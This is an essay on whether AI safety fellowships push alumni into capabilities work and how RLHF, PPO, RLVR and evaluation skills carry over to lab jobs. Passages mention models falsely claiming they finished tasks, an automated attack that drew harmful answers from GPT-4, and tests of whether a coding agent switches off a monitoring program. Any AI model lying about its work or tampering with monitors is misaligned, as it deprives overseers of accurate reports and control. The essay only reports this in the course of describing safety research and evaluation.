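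A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped to recruit people for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, at workshops on AI risk between 2018 and 2020. The participant they most obviously influenced seemed uninterested in AI safety at first, but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, this person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and has stayed there since. The commenter guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but warned that recruiters who can change someone's career with a few conversations spend too little time with that person to foresee what they will do next.

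Kidd replied that very few MATS alumni do capabilities work at frontier labs. He also accepted that people in AI safety thought better of OpenAI in those years, and that the community might later disown some of the companies MATS alumni join now. He didn't know what to do about this beyond encouraging people to question their assumptions. He thought it was generally hard for a safety startup to do more harm than good, with a new frontier AI company as one notable exception.

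The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is the largest possible exception. If field-building produced all three, its past harm could exceed anything that alumni surveys would detect. But Bergal and Habryka insist that benefits be counted as broadly as harms. By that standard, anyone who blames the movement for Anthropic must also credit it with the safety research done there and with independent groups such as Apollo. Although Habryka has doubts about the overall effect, he thinks the movement's years of public warnings may have done more good than the acceleration did harm.

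Much of this disagreement is about how much later the same systems would have been built without the labs' founders. If other companies would have built them a year or two later, the world lost little time, and Bergal doubts that it would have used that time well. If the delay would have been ten years, the loss is enormous. Nobody has a good way to estimate the delay. The answer bears only indirectly on a fellowship today, because the labs already exist.

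Kidd knew of two startups, Mechanize and Calaveras, that came out of the AI safety community and sell reinforcement learning data, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka thought it was too early for this comparison because selling this data had only just become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two.

### Safety work that keeps current models usable

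Some people classed as safety researchers may be speeding up AI development without changing jobs. A commenter on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* asked whether most of them were really working on product safety, which might only make models easier to deploy. The reply was that some people's work probably does do more harm than good, but that everyone disagrees about whose work that is.

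A commenter on Bergal's post explained how this could happen. Methods that keep today's models well behaved may stop working on much more capable ones. If companies always deploy systems slightly more powerful than their methods can handle, better methods lead to more powerful deployments, and the margin of safety never grows. The commenter no longer believed an extreme version of this argument, but still worried that MATS concentrated on keeping the next few models well behaved at the expense of harder problems that come later.

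This objection weakens the quantitative case for the programme more than drift does. Suppose that a quarter of the 80 safety alumni do work with the same overall effect as capabilities work. The break-even ratio falls from 8 to 2, because 20 people move from the safety count to the capabilities count. If half of them do, it falls to 0.8. On Kidd's estimates of h/g, the programme would still do much more good than harm, but someone who thought the two kinds of researcher mattered equally would now oppose it.

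Defenders can reply that well-behaved models are useful for safety too. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter defended companies that build training environments for better behaviour. Current models often make false claims about whether they have finished a task, so a lie told for a dangerous reason would be hard to spot. If training removed the ordinary lies, monitoring software could flag any that remained. The commenter thought it more likely than not that ordinary methods, done well, would produce AI systems trustworthy enough to help make their successors safe. They saw one main drawback, which was that AI companies would look more competent than they are and the public might miss some early warnings.

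In the *Cognitive Revolution* interview, Kidd gave an economic version of the reply. He argued that customers won't accept a much weaker model because it is safer, so researchers have to reduce the "alignment tax", the performance a company gives up to make its model safe. Once one company sells a safe model that is nearly as good as the best, its competitors have no excuse for not doing the same, and governments can require it of them. The argument depends on governments acting, and Kidd called the current race between companies reckless.

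Habryka accepted that some training environments could help, especially those for monitoring. He expected most to be more like an exercise in navigating Wikipedia, which its makers would sell as a way to reduce false statements but which would mainly make the model more capable.

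## The case for teaching conceptual or independent research instead

A programme that wanted fewer of its alumni to end up in capabilities work could teach *conceptual research* instead, meaning work on definitions, threat models and theory that needs little or no model training. Or it could keep its syllabus but prepare fellows for *independent research*, which people do without an employer, usually on a grant.

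Fellowships could teach conceptual research without teaching independent research, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse because many theorists live on grants. ARENA's 2023 course was mostly about building and training models, yet 12 of the 15 participants who answered a question about the final project agreed that it had left them better prepared for independent research. Theorists can also hold salaried jobs. PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS) offers two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto, on mathematical foundations for AI.

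Theorists can also train to work independently on grants, as they did at Refine, a 2022 incubator, and do now in the fellowship run by Iliad, a group for mathematicians. Fewer programs train people for independent research that is hands-on. OpenAI describes its fellowship as support for independent research by outsiders, but it only loosely fits this category because the company pays the stipends and supplies mentors.

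| | Leads mainly to a job | Leads mainly to independent research |
|---|---|---|
| **Hands-on** | ARENA; Anthropic's fellowship | OpenAI's fellowship; an ARENA graduate who continues a final project on a grant |
| **Conceptual** | PrincInt's postdocs at the Fields Institute | Refine; Iliad's fellowship |

### Arguments for each change

Someone who has spent a month proving theorems about idealised agents has practised almost nothing that a product team does, so on Thorndike and Woodworth's account, little of that month should carry over to a product job. Such theorems should also help capabilities teams less than a better training method would, which matters if the spillover from safety research does more harm than the alumni who leave safety work.

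The fullest recent argument for conceptual training comes from AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory that ran in 2026, and has little to do with whether skills transfer to capabilities or product work. The seminar started from the claim that the field lacks good concepts of mind, values and purpose, and so cannot yet state its central problem properly. Funders reward work that is easy to assess, and most training programmes want results within months, so newcomers pick problems for which other sciences already have methods. In AFFINE's view, much of the resulting work is about controlling weak or moderately strong systems rather than aligning systems far more intelligent than people.

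AFFINE also expects AI models to take over well-specified work first, because they are improving fastest on problems where a program can check the answer. Someone will still have to decide which questions matter and whether the models' work answers them, and it is hard to judge work you could not do yourself. This is a good reason to doubt the long-term value of a month of PyTorch exercises. But AFFINE lists technical mathematics alongside coding as something models now do well, so its argument supports teaching people to frame questions much more than teaching them to prove theorems.

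Ryan Kidd of MATS would point out that theory has had few successes so far. AFFINE could reply that the search for foundations has been neglected, so its record is weak evidence. Neither side can prove its point by counting past successes, because there have been few of them and few people have tried.

Independent research more directly affects where people end up working. The shortage of secure safety jobs pushes some people towards capabilities teams, and a grant reduces that pressure whatever their skills. An engineer with two years of funding for research on AI control can use everything ARENA taught and still pass Oliver Habryka's incentive test. On its face, this seems to me the better of the two proposals because it doesn't try to reduce drift by making fellows less employable.

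Training people for independent research would mean teaching them how funders decide. Kidd told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that researchers have a fairly standard path, which is to publish an excellent paper and get a reference from a leading researcher. People who want to found an organisation have no such path, and large charitable funders often start them on three to six months of seed money. Iliad planned a pilot residency with PIBBSS that would prepare researchers to seek funding. According to *PIBBSS research residency 2026*, they would spend six weeks on mathematical work with a mentor and finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders.

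The protection lasts only as long as the funding. A six-month grant would only have postponed the decision about whether to work in capabilities for the ARENA participant who expected to do so.

### Iliad, PIBBSS and other current programmes

Iliad's Intensive is the closest equivalent to ARENA for theorists. It is a taught course, and Iliad tells applicants to expect "more math and less coding" than at ARENA. In April 2026 it admitted 16 of 40 applicants, mainly for their mathematical expertise, and gave each of the 16 $5,000 towards travel and housing. The course ran from ten until six, five days a week for four weeks, and combined lectures, papers, discussions, proofs and code.

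RLHF shows how the two courses differ. ARENA's participants implement it, while Iliad's students ask when it would work. RLHF infers a reward function R, a score for each answer, from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual assumption is that people are "Boltzmann-rational", so that they prefer answer A to answer B with probability

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Students show that RLHF arrives at the right objective if people usually pick the better answer and make fewer mistakes as the gap in quality grows. They then examine how real people depart from this, for instance when an answer is too complicated for them to judge. Other days cover agents that modify themselves, ways to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and debate, in which two AI systems argue so that a human judge has to check only small steps of a long argument.

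Even this course includes a day of machine-learning engineering. Students write training loops in PyTorch, rent GPUs, try fine-tuning services and follow a language model from pretraining to RLHF. On the interpretability day, they train sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's activations into simpler features. For reinforcement learning, they choose between a sheet of proofs and ARENA's introductory day. Iliad thought students enjoyed the coding, but reported that the teaching was uneven and that the choice of topics did not convince everyone.

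Iliad's Fellowship offers about three months of mentored research. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* says the London cohort runs from 7 September to 4 December with an allowance of $6,000 a month, and that Iliad selects applicants on "estimated mathematical strength". According to an AI-written listing from Effective Altruism, fellows also get help securing 6 to 24 months of donor funding. The listing says applicants need a doctorate or postdoc in a relevant field, but Iliad says it wants the sort of people who would have a doctorate and does not require one.

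Iliad (2026) has since added cohorts that start in October, November and December, on the grounds that "timelines are short" (very powerful AI may arrive soon). Short timelines are an awkward reason to train theorists, whose work tends to take longest to become useful, unless AI systems also speed up theory. The programmes are too new to provide much evidence about their fellows' careers. The most informative outcome will be how many fellows win a second grant after the first runs out.

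Since 2022, PIBBSS has paired researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with AI safety mentors for about three months. Most are doctoral students or postdocs. Applicants write a personal statement, then develop a project and find a mentor during interviews. In 2023, PIBBSS had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The fellows joined reading groups on AI risk, worked remotely for the first half of the program and then spent six weeks together in Prague. Each wrote three reports on the project's goal, its progress and how it might fail, and presented the results at a symposium.

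Much of the 2023 work needed no model training. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed strict liability and punitive damages to make AI developers bear uninsurable risks. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that would meet several requirements of decision theory at once, and worked out which requirements conflict. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, asked what groups of language models might do that a single model could not.

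A year later, in 2024, the PIBBSS fellowship had moved closer to mainstream machine learning. PIBBSS noted more engagement with present-day systems, and half of the twelve projects concerned language models or their components. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, found that the features sparse autoencoders extract often occur together, although researchers had tended to treat them as independent. Six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at seven out of ten or higher. One of the improvements PIBBSS identified was more technical support for experiments, which suggests that a fellowship for theorists can come under pressure to teach engineering.

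MATS instead offers theory as one track within a larger programme. Fellows on that track study different material, but they are in the same cohort as the engineers, and the cohort's mentors include frontier-lab researchers.

AFFINE went furthest in removing the pressure to produce anything. Its thirty participants offered to teach each other topics through an app, and spent much of the month at whiteboards. At first they kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped when the organisers told them plainly to do ambitious theory and not to try anything they could finish in a month. Participants later rated the seminar 9.1 out of ten for whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. These scores have the same weaknesses as ARENA's self-ratings, and AFFINE gave no employment figures.

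### Refine and AI Safety Camp

Conjecture, an AI company, hosted the now-defunct Refine program from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Existing mentors mostly drew newcomers into a few established lines of research, and the organizers wanted researchers with radically different agendas, so they planned to give participants a little teaching and a lot of feedback on their own ideas.

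Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, scored it at zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research, but not along radically different lines. One was still developing an agenda, one had found an opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed more skills before working on alignment. All five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research.

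Shimi blamed the selection and the teaching. He had advertised mostly in places where people already thought alike, so he was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought such a programme had to select strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could bear the financial and emotional strain of independent research, generated their own ideas, and could admit mistakes. Each participant fell short on at least one of these criteria.

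Shimi also came to doubt the goal, because training people to find new agendas leaves the next generation to work out what would solve the problem, which makes more sense if there is plenty of time. Conjecture planned no second cohort, and Shimi returned to research. In a later comment, he wrote that MATS and PIBBSS were filling the gap that had frustrated him.

Zero out of five is not as bad as it sounds, because few programmes of any kind would lead participants to original agendas within three months. The result does suggest that a course cannot easily produce people with original agendas on demand. It is almost no evidence about drift, since Shimi wrote only weeks after the five people had finished.

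AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, offers a cheaper route. Participants work in small teams, usually part-time and online, on a project that a more experienced person proposes. The projects range from theory to experiments. In a 2024 assessment commissioned by the organisers, the consultancy Arb Research estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. Unlike most programmes' figures, this is an attempt to count the people a programme *adds* to safety. The break-even ratio requires that number and a matching estimate for capabilities work.

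### Smaller changes to a hands-on course

A programme can also keep its exercises and change other parts of the programme. The easiest change is to select for commitment, as ARENA already does. But applicants know what the selectors want, and a well-informed person can write a convincing answer without meaning it.

Reading about threat models might strengthen people's reasons for staying in safety. In 2023, ARENA admitted that its reading groups had been poorly organised and planned to tie them to each week's exercises. For example, participants implementing RLHF would also read about reward misspecification, where a system pursues a badly chosen goal. The reading takes little time away from the coding. It is unknown whether it changes anyone's career, and people already familiar with the arguments may gain little from another week of them.

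Requiring a safety project would change even less at ARENA, because everyone on the 2023 course chose one anyway. Their topics included how a maze-solving network comes to pursue the wrong goal and an automated attack that got GPT-4 and other models to produce harmful answers. A compulsory project may matter more in programmes with broader intakes. The requirement affects what participants practise their skills on, but someone who learns to find faults in a model can use the same methods to improve a product.

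Finally, a programme can withhold material that might help capabilities research, as ARENA did in 2023 with attacks on models, evaluations and scalable oversight. The evaluations material would have covered how to prompt language models and write "scaffolding", the code that lets a model act as an agent. Participants could still choose these topics when they replicated a paper, and ARENA later devoted a full week to evaluations.

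Withholding material hurts other safety programmes. Six of the 15 people in a MATS cohort trained by Neel Nanda ranked ARENA's exercises among their three most helpful resources, and another bootcamp, ML4Good, asked to use parts of the course. Keeping the exercises from capabilities engineers also keeps them from these people, who probably have fewer alternatives than staff at an AI company. A delay is easier to defend for a new technique than for prompting and scaffolding, which thousands of engineers were learning anyway.

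After its 2023 course, ARENA dropped its chapter on training at scale, which would have appealed to a frontier lab, and moved the most important parts into other chapters. It did so because participants had given the chapter's structure a median rating of only five out of ten. The change may have made the course less useful to capabilities teams, but ARENA didn't intend that.

### Whether theory transfers less

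Some people with conceptual training have gone on to frontier labs. PIBBSS named OpenAI and Anthropic among its alumni's destinations in its report on 2023, and mentioned Anthropic again when recruiting for 2025. PIBBSS (2026) lists Anthropic and Google, along with universities and the UK AI Security Institute, among the destinations of its more than 73 alumni, but doesn't give the number at each or their roles. Some or all of those at the labs may be on safety teams, so it is unclear how many do capabilities work.

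Theories also vary in how useful they are for capabilities and product work. It is hard to see how a chatbot company would use a theorem about whether an agent can trust its successor. But a method that traces a model's behaviour to its training data could help anyone choose better data, and a good theory of why neural networks learn would interest every frontier lab. Theory can also lead to experiments on real models. PIBBSS (2024) cites work that used computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, to explain a geometric pattern in transformer activations. A programme that wanted to limit spillover would therefore have to choose among theories, just as a hands-on programme can choose among projects.

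Shimi's examples of the researchers Refine hoped to produce included "Paul", meaning Paul Christiano, who is known for conceptual work on alignment and also helped develop RLHF. One case proves little about the average theorist, but it shows that someone with a talent for conceptual work can greatly affect products once they apply it to real systems.

A course that selects for mathematical strength admits people whom AI companies might want to hire whatever it teaches them, and who, on ARENA's estimates, could learn the engineering on their own in a couple of months. If an Iliad graduate or one of ARENA's programmers later joins a capabilities team, the company may have hired them for talent they had before the course. A simple comparison of the two groups' careers would therefore mix the effects of teaching and selection.

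*Where do MATS alumni go?* can't separate these effects because its survey had no comparison group, and its 123 respondents chose to answer and lean towards the engaged and successful. MATS could learn more by following both the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. This became more practical in summer 2026, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving it to each research stream. To compare theory with engineering, Iliad and ARENA could randomly assign applicants who would be happy on either course. They would need several years of shared cohorts, since each course takes only a few dozen people at a time.

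Recruitment may matter more than teaching or talent. Kidd defends MATS partly by arguing that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway. PIBBSS tries to recruit people who would not have, such as biologists and philosophers, and Iliad looks for mathematicians and physicists. When one of them moves into safety, the programme can claim more credit than MATS can for a machine-learning student. But if one of them later joins a capabilities team, the programme has probably added a capabilities researcher who would otherwise have stayed in another field. A conceptual fellowship could therefore send a smaller share of its alumni into capabilities work than a hands-on one, yet have caused more of those moves.

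## How far fine-tuning and reinforcement learning skills carry over

"Dual-use" can describe RLHF as a technique or as a skill. The technique is dual-use because the same procedure can make a model safer or make it a better product. It doesn't follow that someone who learned RLHF for safety work could do a capabilities or product job just as well. An AI company may depend on RLHF and still have little use for a person who has only run it for a few days on a small model.

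### Demonstrations and rankings

The best-known method for RLHF on language models came from OpenAI's alignment team. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the team turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Jacob Hilton, whose deep learning course ARENA later drew on, was a co-author.

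The team began by collecting prompts, mostly from customers trying out an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's website. It removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per user and filtered out personal details. It also split the prompts into training and test sets by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had chosen with a screening test, then wrote good answers to some of the prompts.

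In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on these demonstrations. It reads a prompt and predicts the contractor's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training raises the probability it gives to each correct token. The code is short, but deciding when to stop training takes judgement. InstructGPT's error on examples held back from training, the usual measure of overfitting, started to rise after one pass through about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes anyway, because people's ratings of the answers kept improving.

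Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. Training minimises this loss:

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

θ is the reward model's weights, x the prompt, y_w the answer the contractor preferred and y_l the one they ranked lower. r_θ is the score, and log is the natural logarithm. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. K is the number of answers the contractor ranked, and C(K,2) is the number of pairs among them, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Dividing by C(K,2) stops prompts with long rankings from dominating. E is the average over the dataset of comparisons.

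Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so this pair adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss before averaging. If the scores were reversed, σ(−1) would be 0.27 and the pair would add 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the scores towards the contractors' order. The σ of the score difference is the same "Boltzmann-rational" probability that Iliad's students examine.

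The resulting scores are only a rough guide to quality. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors who had trained them, and 70% accurate for other contractors.

### PPO and the penalty for drift

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model to score higher. PPO began as a general method for reinforcement learning. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It maximises

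L(θ) = E[ min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ].

θ is the language model's weights, and t is a position in the text. ρ_t is the probability that the updated model gives the token at that position, divided by the probability that the model gave it before the update. A_t, the *advantage*, estimates how much better that token was than what the model would usually have written. In practice, PPO uses another learned function to make this estimate (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026). The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit, min takes the smaller of the two products, and E is the average over a batch. Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2 for ε.

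For example, suppose a token has an advantage of 2 and an update raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.15. The ratio is 1.5, so the unclipped product is 3. The clipped ratio is 1.2, which gives 2.4, and PPO uses the smaller product. Raising the probability to 0.12 would already give 2.4, so raising it further in that update doesn't improve the objective. If the advantage were −2, the products would be −3 and −2.4. PPO would use −3, so the gradient would still push the probability back down at full strength.

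Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on its updates. They noted that changing only a few lines of code turns a simpler algorithm into PPO, which is one reason a bootcamp can teach it in a week.

Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still take a model a long way from where it began. It may then find odd answers that score well with the reward model without being good. InstructGPT's training therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

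penalised reward = r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. π_RL is the probability that the model in training gives y, π_SFT is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave y before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and has a log ratio of 3, while a more unusual answer scores 2.2 and has a log ratio of 8. With β at 0.1, the penalised rewards are 1.7 and 1.4, so the less unusual answer gets the higher reward.

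After ARENA's eighth run, participants rated their confidence in implementing RLHF at 8.5 out of ten, up from 4.6, but they were asked to assume they would start with working PPO code. Learners can practise these skills on a small model. For example, a project by djdumpling (2025), partly inspired by ARENA's earlier material, used PPO and an adjustable drift penalty to fine-tune GPT-2 on the sentiment of film reviews, with computing credits from a cloud company. The steps are much like those used for InstructGPT, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

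### Rewards that a program can check

Much of the training that makes models better at reasoning now uses RLVR, which needs no reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links RLVR's rise to systems that work through a problem before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLVR is now the dominant way to post-train such models, and GRPO is the usual algorithm for it.

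In the procedure that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model writes several answers to a question, and the checking program, or verifier, gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Some engineers add a small reward for putting the answer in the right format.

With GRPO, if one of four answers is correct, the group's average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The usual version also divides these numbers by their standard deviation. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Someone therefore has to find questions that the model gets right some of the time, which is hardest in fields that its training data barely covers.

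*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, advises engineers to make tasks checkable whenever possible. A verifier takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same answer the same score, whereas a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a learned reward model. The guide says open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be made checkable, so learned rewards are still worth using there despite their drawbacks.

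### Changing the target

The same training code can serve very different aims. The table gives plausible choices for four of them.

| Target | Data | Reward | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Dangerous requests, mixed with harmless ones that look similar | A reward model trained on rankings that put refusals first only for the dangerous requests | How often the model refuses each kind |
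| General helpfulness | Everyday prompts from users | A reward model trained on users' or contractors' rankings | How often people prefer the new model's answers |
| Coding | Programming problems | 1 if the program passes its tests, otherwise 0 | New problems with hidden tests |
| Customer service | Past conversations and the company's rules | Rankings by support staff, or a check that the model issued the right refund | Complaints resolved and rules broken |

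Supervised fine-tuning and PPO work the same way in every row, and so does the drift penalty if the engineer keeps it. The engineer replaces the data, the source of the reward and the tests, and may have to adjust settings such as β. This is near transfer. The engineer's knowledge carries over, except for knowledge of the subject, such as which chemistry questions are dangerous or when a customer deserves a refund.

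InstructGPT served both safety and product goals. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, although it was no less biased.

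Ouyang and colleagues changed their priorities without changing the method. During training, they put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might be harmful, because the alternative required difficult design decisions. For the final evaluations, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. On their form, the contractors marked whether an answer gave harmful advice and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

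### What the labs want from applicants

Labs use the techniques that ARENA teaches. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) is an advert for a New York job training the Claude models that customers use, at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The role's purpose is to improve a product, but Anthropic's London advert for it describes RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, as "alignment methodologies".

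The overlap is just as clear in other jobs. OpenAI's Model Experience team shapes ChatGPT's character with human data, reward models and post-training, a method close to InstructGPT's. Anthropic's advertised *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* role involves building reinforcement learning environments for office work. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* role includes work on both "AI alignment and capabilities".

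It is much less clear that someone fresh from a bootcamp could get these jobs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025, updated August 2026) lists at least four years of software engineering among its criteria. The job is to build the systems researchers use to run RLHF, but experience implementing RLHF is optional. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* also lists reinforcement learning experience as optional, but asks for industry experience in machine-learning research. Applicants for that job don't need publications, so a fellow's paper may help less than a few years in a company.

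Google is stricter when hiring for post-training itself. Its *Research Engineer, Gemini Code Post-training, DeepMind* (2026), as copied on an outside job board, requires experience with post-training, reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on large language models, as well as five years of software engineering or of research developing machine-learning models. Google's more senior *Staff Research Engineer and Scientist, Gemini Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years of developing and launching technical products.

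| Step on the course | A job that uses it | What the job calls for besides |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small model | Anthropic, production post-training | Distributed computing, and readiness to deal with incidents at weekends |
| RLHF with working PPO code | Anthropic, RL engineering | Finding out why a training run has slowed down |
| Writing PPO and GRPO | OpenAI, RL and reasoning | A background in reinforcement learning research |
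| RLVR on checkable tasks | Anthropic, RL research | Concurrent programming and systems design |

OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* role looks more open to a strong fellow. OpenAI sets no minimum years of experience and wants machine-learning engineering skills, research experience and the ability to build evaluations. But it also hopes for experience with "novel and highly capable models", which a month of exercises is unlikely to provide.

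### Scale, data and long runs

The largest gap is in training across many chips. A frontier model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the model and its data among thousands and keep them supplied with work. ARENA taught some of this in 2023 but then dropped the chapter. ARENA reports that in its 2026 runs, a teaching assistant managed the computing infrastructure for all participants. This gave them more time for the exercises but less practice managing infrastructure, which is a large part of the job.

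Data is also harder to handle at scale. A bootcamp participant can read much of a small dataset and remove the bad examples by hand. For one research engineering role, Anthropic looks for people who can build data pipelines at scale, and lists fine-tuning and RLHF only as extras. InstructGPT's reward model used only 33,000 prompts, but it overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the comparisons together, so they had to process all the comparisons from each prompt at once. They also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

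Some training runs last for weeks. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* describes a team whose duties include "babysitting" the final training run of the agents OpenAI sells. Its engineers deal with failing hardware, numerical errors and bottlenecks in the systems that generate the model's answers. A participant can quickly restart a failed classroom exercise, but restarting a run at a frontier lab can waste a great deal of expensive computing, so someone has to work out whether a strange graph shows a real problem.

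Judging whether a training run is healthy takes experience as well as theory. In a lecture on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows a GRPO run on an openly available 7-billion-parameter model. Over about a million attempts, the reward rises while the model drifts away from its starting point and then wanders. Lambert calls this pattern healthy, and the engineers had set the drift penalty to zero, but someone who had learned that drift is dangerous might stop the run.

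### Whether the same person can do both jobs

The technique is clearly dual-use, since OpenAI's alignment team and today's product teams have used much the same procedure. But there is only weak evidence that a bootcamp alone teaches a dual-use skill. Participants in ARENA's eighth run thought they could have learned the reinforcement learning material by themselves in 3.3 weeks. Anthropic's RL Engineering role pays $500,000 to $850,000 a year. The company is unlikely to pay that much for something a good programmer can learn in less than a month, so most of the salary is presumably for experience that ARENA doesn't provide.

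Some participants already have that experience. ARENA reports that seven of the 29 participants in its seventh run had worked as software engineers for at least a year, compared with four of 26 in the eighth. At most that many could have met a four-year requirement for professional software engineering, and probably fewer did. For an engineer with six years at a cloud company, though, a few weeks of RLHF and RLVR might fill the main gap in an application. The course brings that engineer much closer to a capabilities job than it brings a recent graduate or an epidemiologist.

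Adverts are also imperfect evidence because they describe the candidates companies would like, and companies often hire people who don't meet every requirement. These adverts come from capabilities and product teams, so they don't show whether safety teams that train models require less. Longer fellowships may prepare people better than ARENA does, and Anthropic expects the skills of its safety and reinforcement learning fellows to overlap.

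A junior fellow could also acquire the missing experience later. Someone who joined a lab's safety team after a fellowship and spent two years training models on the company's own systems would have much of what its post-training teams want, but would have learned most of it at the lab. If they then moved into capabilities work, a programme that had helped them get the safety job would share some responsibility, but its week on PPO would have contributed very little.

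RLVR may be an exception, because someone can write useful training tasks without knowing how to run a large cluster. Fellows can use small models to practise writing problems and the programs that check the answers. A startup such as Mechanize or Calaveras can sell the tasks to a lab that does the training itself. Writing such tasks is probably the part of ARENA's reinforcement learning week that leads most directly to paid capabilities work.

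## How far evaluation and interpretability skills carry over

A test needs a task and a program to check the answer, so anyone who can write these for training can also write a test. ARENA teaches test writing in its week on evaluations and spends another week mostly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. AI companies use skills from both weeks, but evaluation skills carry over more directly and to many more employers.

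### One pipeline, two questions

A safety researcher might test whether a coding agent follows an instruction to leave a monitoring program running when switching it off would make the agent's job easier. A shop might test whether its customer-service agent handles refunds correctly. To run these evaluations, both have to build much the same components, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes in detail.

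A safety researcher testing whether an agent will tamper with a monitor and a shop testing a refund agent both start by writing tasks. The researcher sets up a server with a slow job to finish and an instruction to leave the monitor alone. The shop writes a complaint from a frustrated customer and fills a mock database with orders, prices and dates. Each set of tasks has to include cases that call for the opposite behaviour. If every customer in the test deserved a refund, an agent that refunded everyone would get a perfect score. The researcher likewise needs some tasks in which the administrator does want the monitor turned off.

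Tasks also have to be clear enough that two experts would agree on whether an attempt had succeeded. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. If the instructions don't specify where to save a script, but the grading program checks only one location, a good agent can fail even if its script works.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluator needs agent software that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. In the monitoring test, the tools run inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the agent can't do any damage. The refund agent needs a mock billing system and a second model to play the customer. Anthropic also uses simulated users in its alignment audits, which put a model through long, hostile conversations.

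The next step is the grader, which should examine what the agent did as well as what it says it did. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article on Salesforce's engineering blog, Banerjee imagines an agent that tells a customer "I have processed your refund" without ever calling the refund tool. The conversation looks perfect, but the invoice is still open. The shop's grader should therefore check the billing system, just as the researcher's should check that the monitor is still running. In Anthropic's version of the refund task, code also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, while a model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly.

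Suppose the agent succeeds on 124 of 200 tasks, or 62%. If the tasks are a fair sample of the situations the evaluator cares about, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.62 × 0.38/200) ≈ 0.034.

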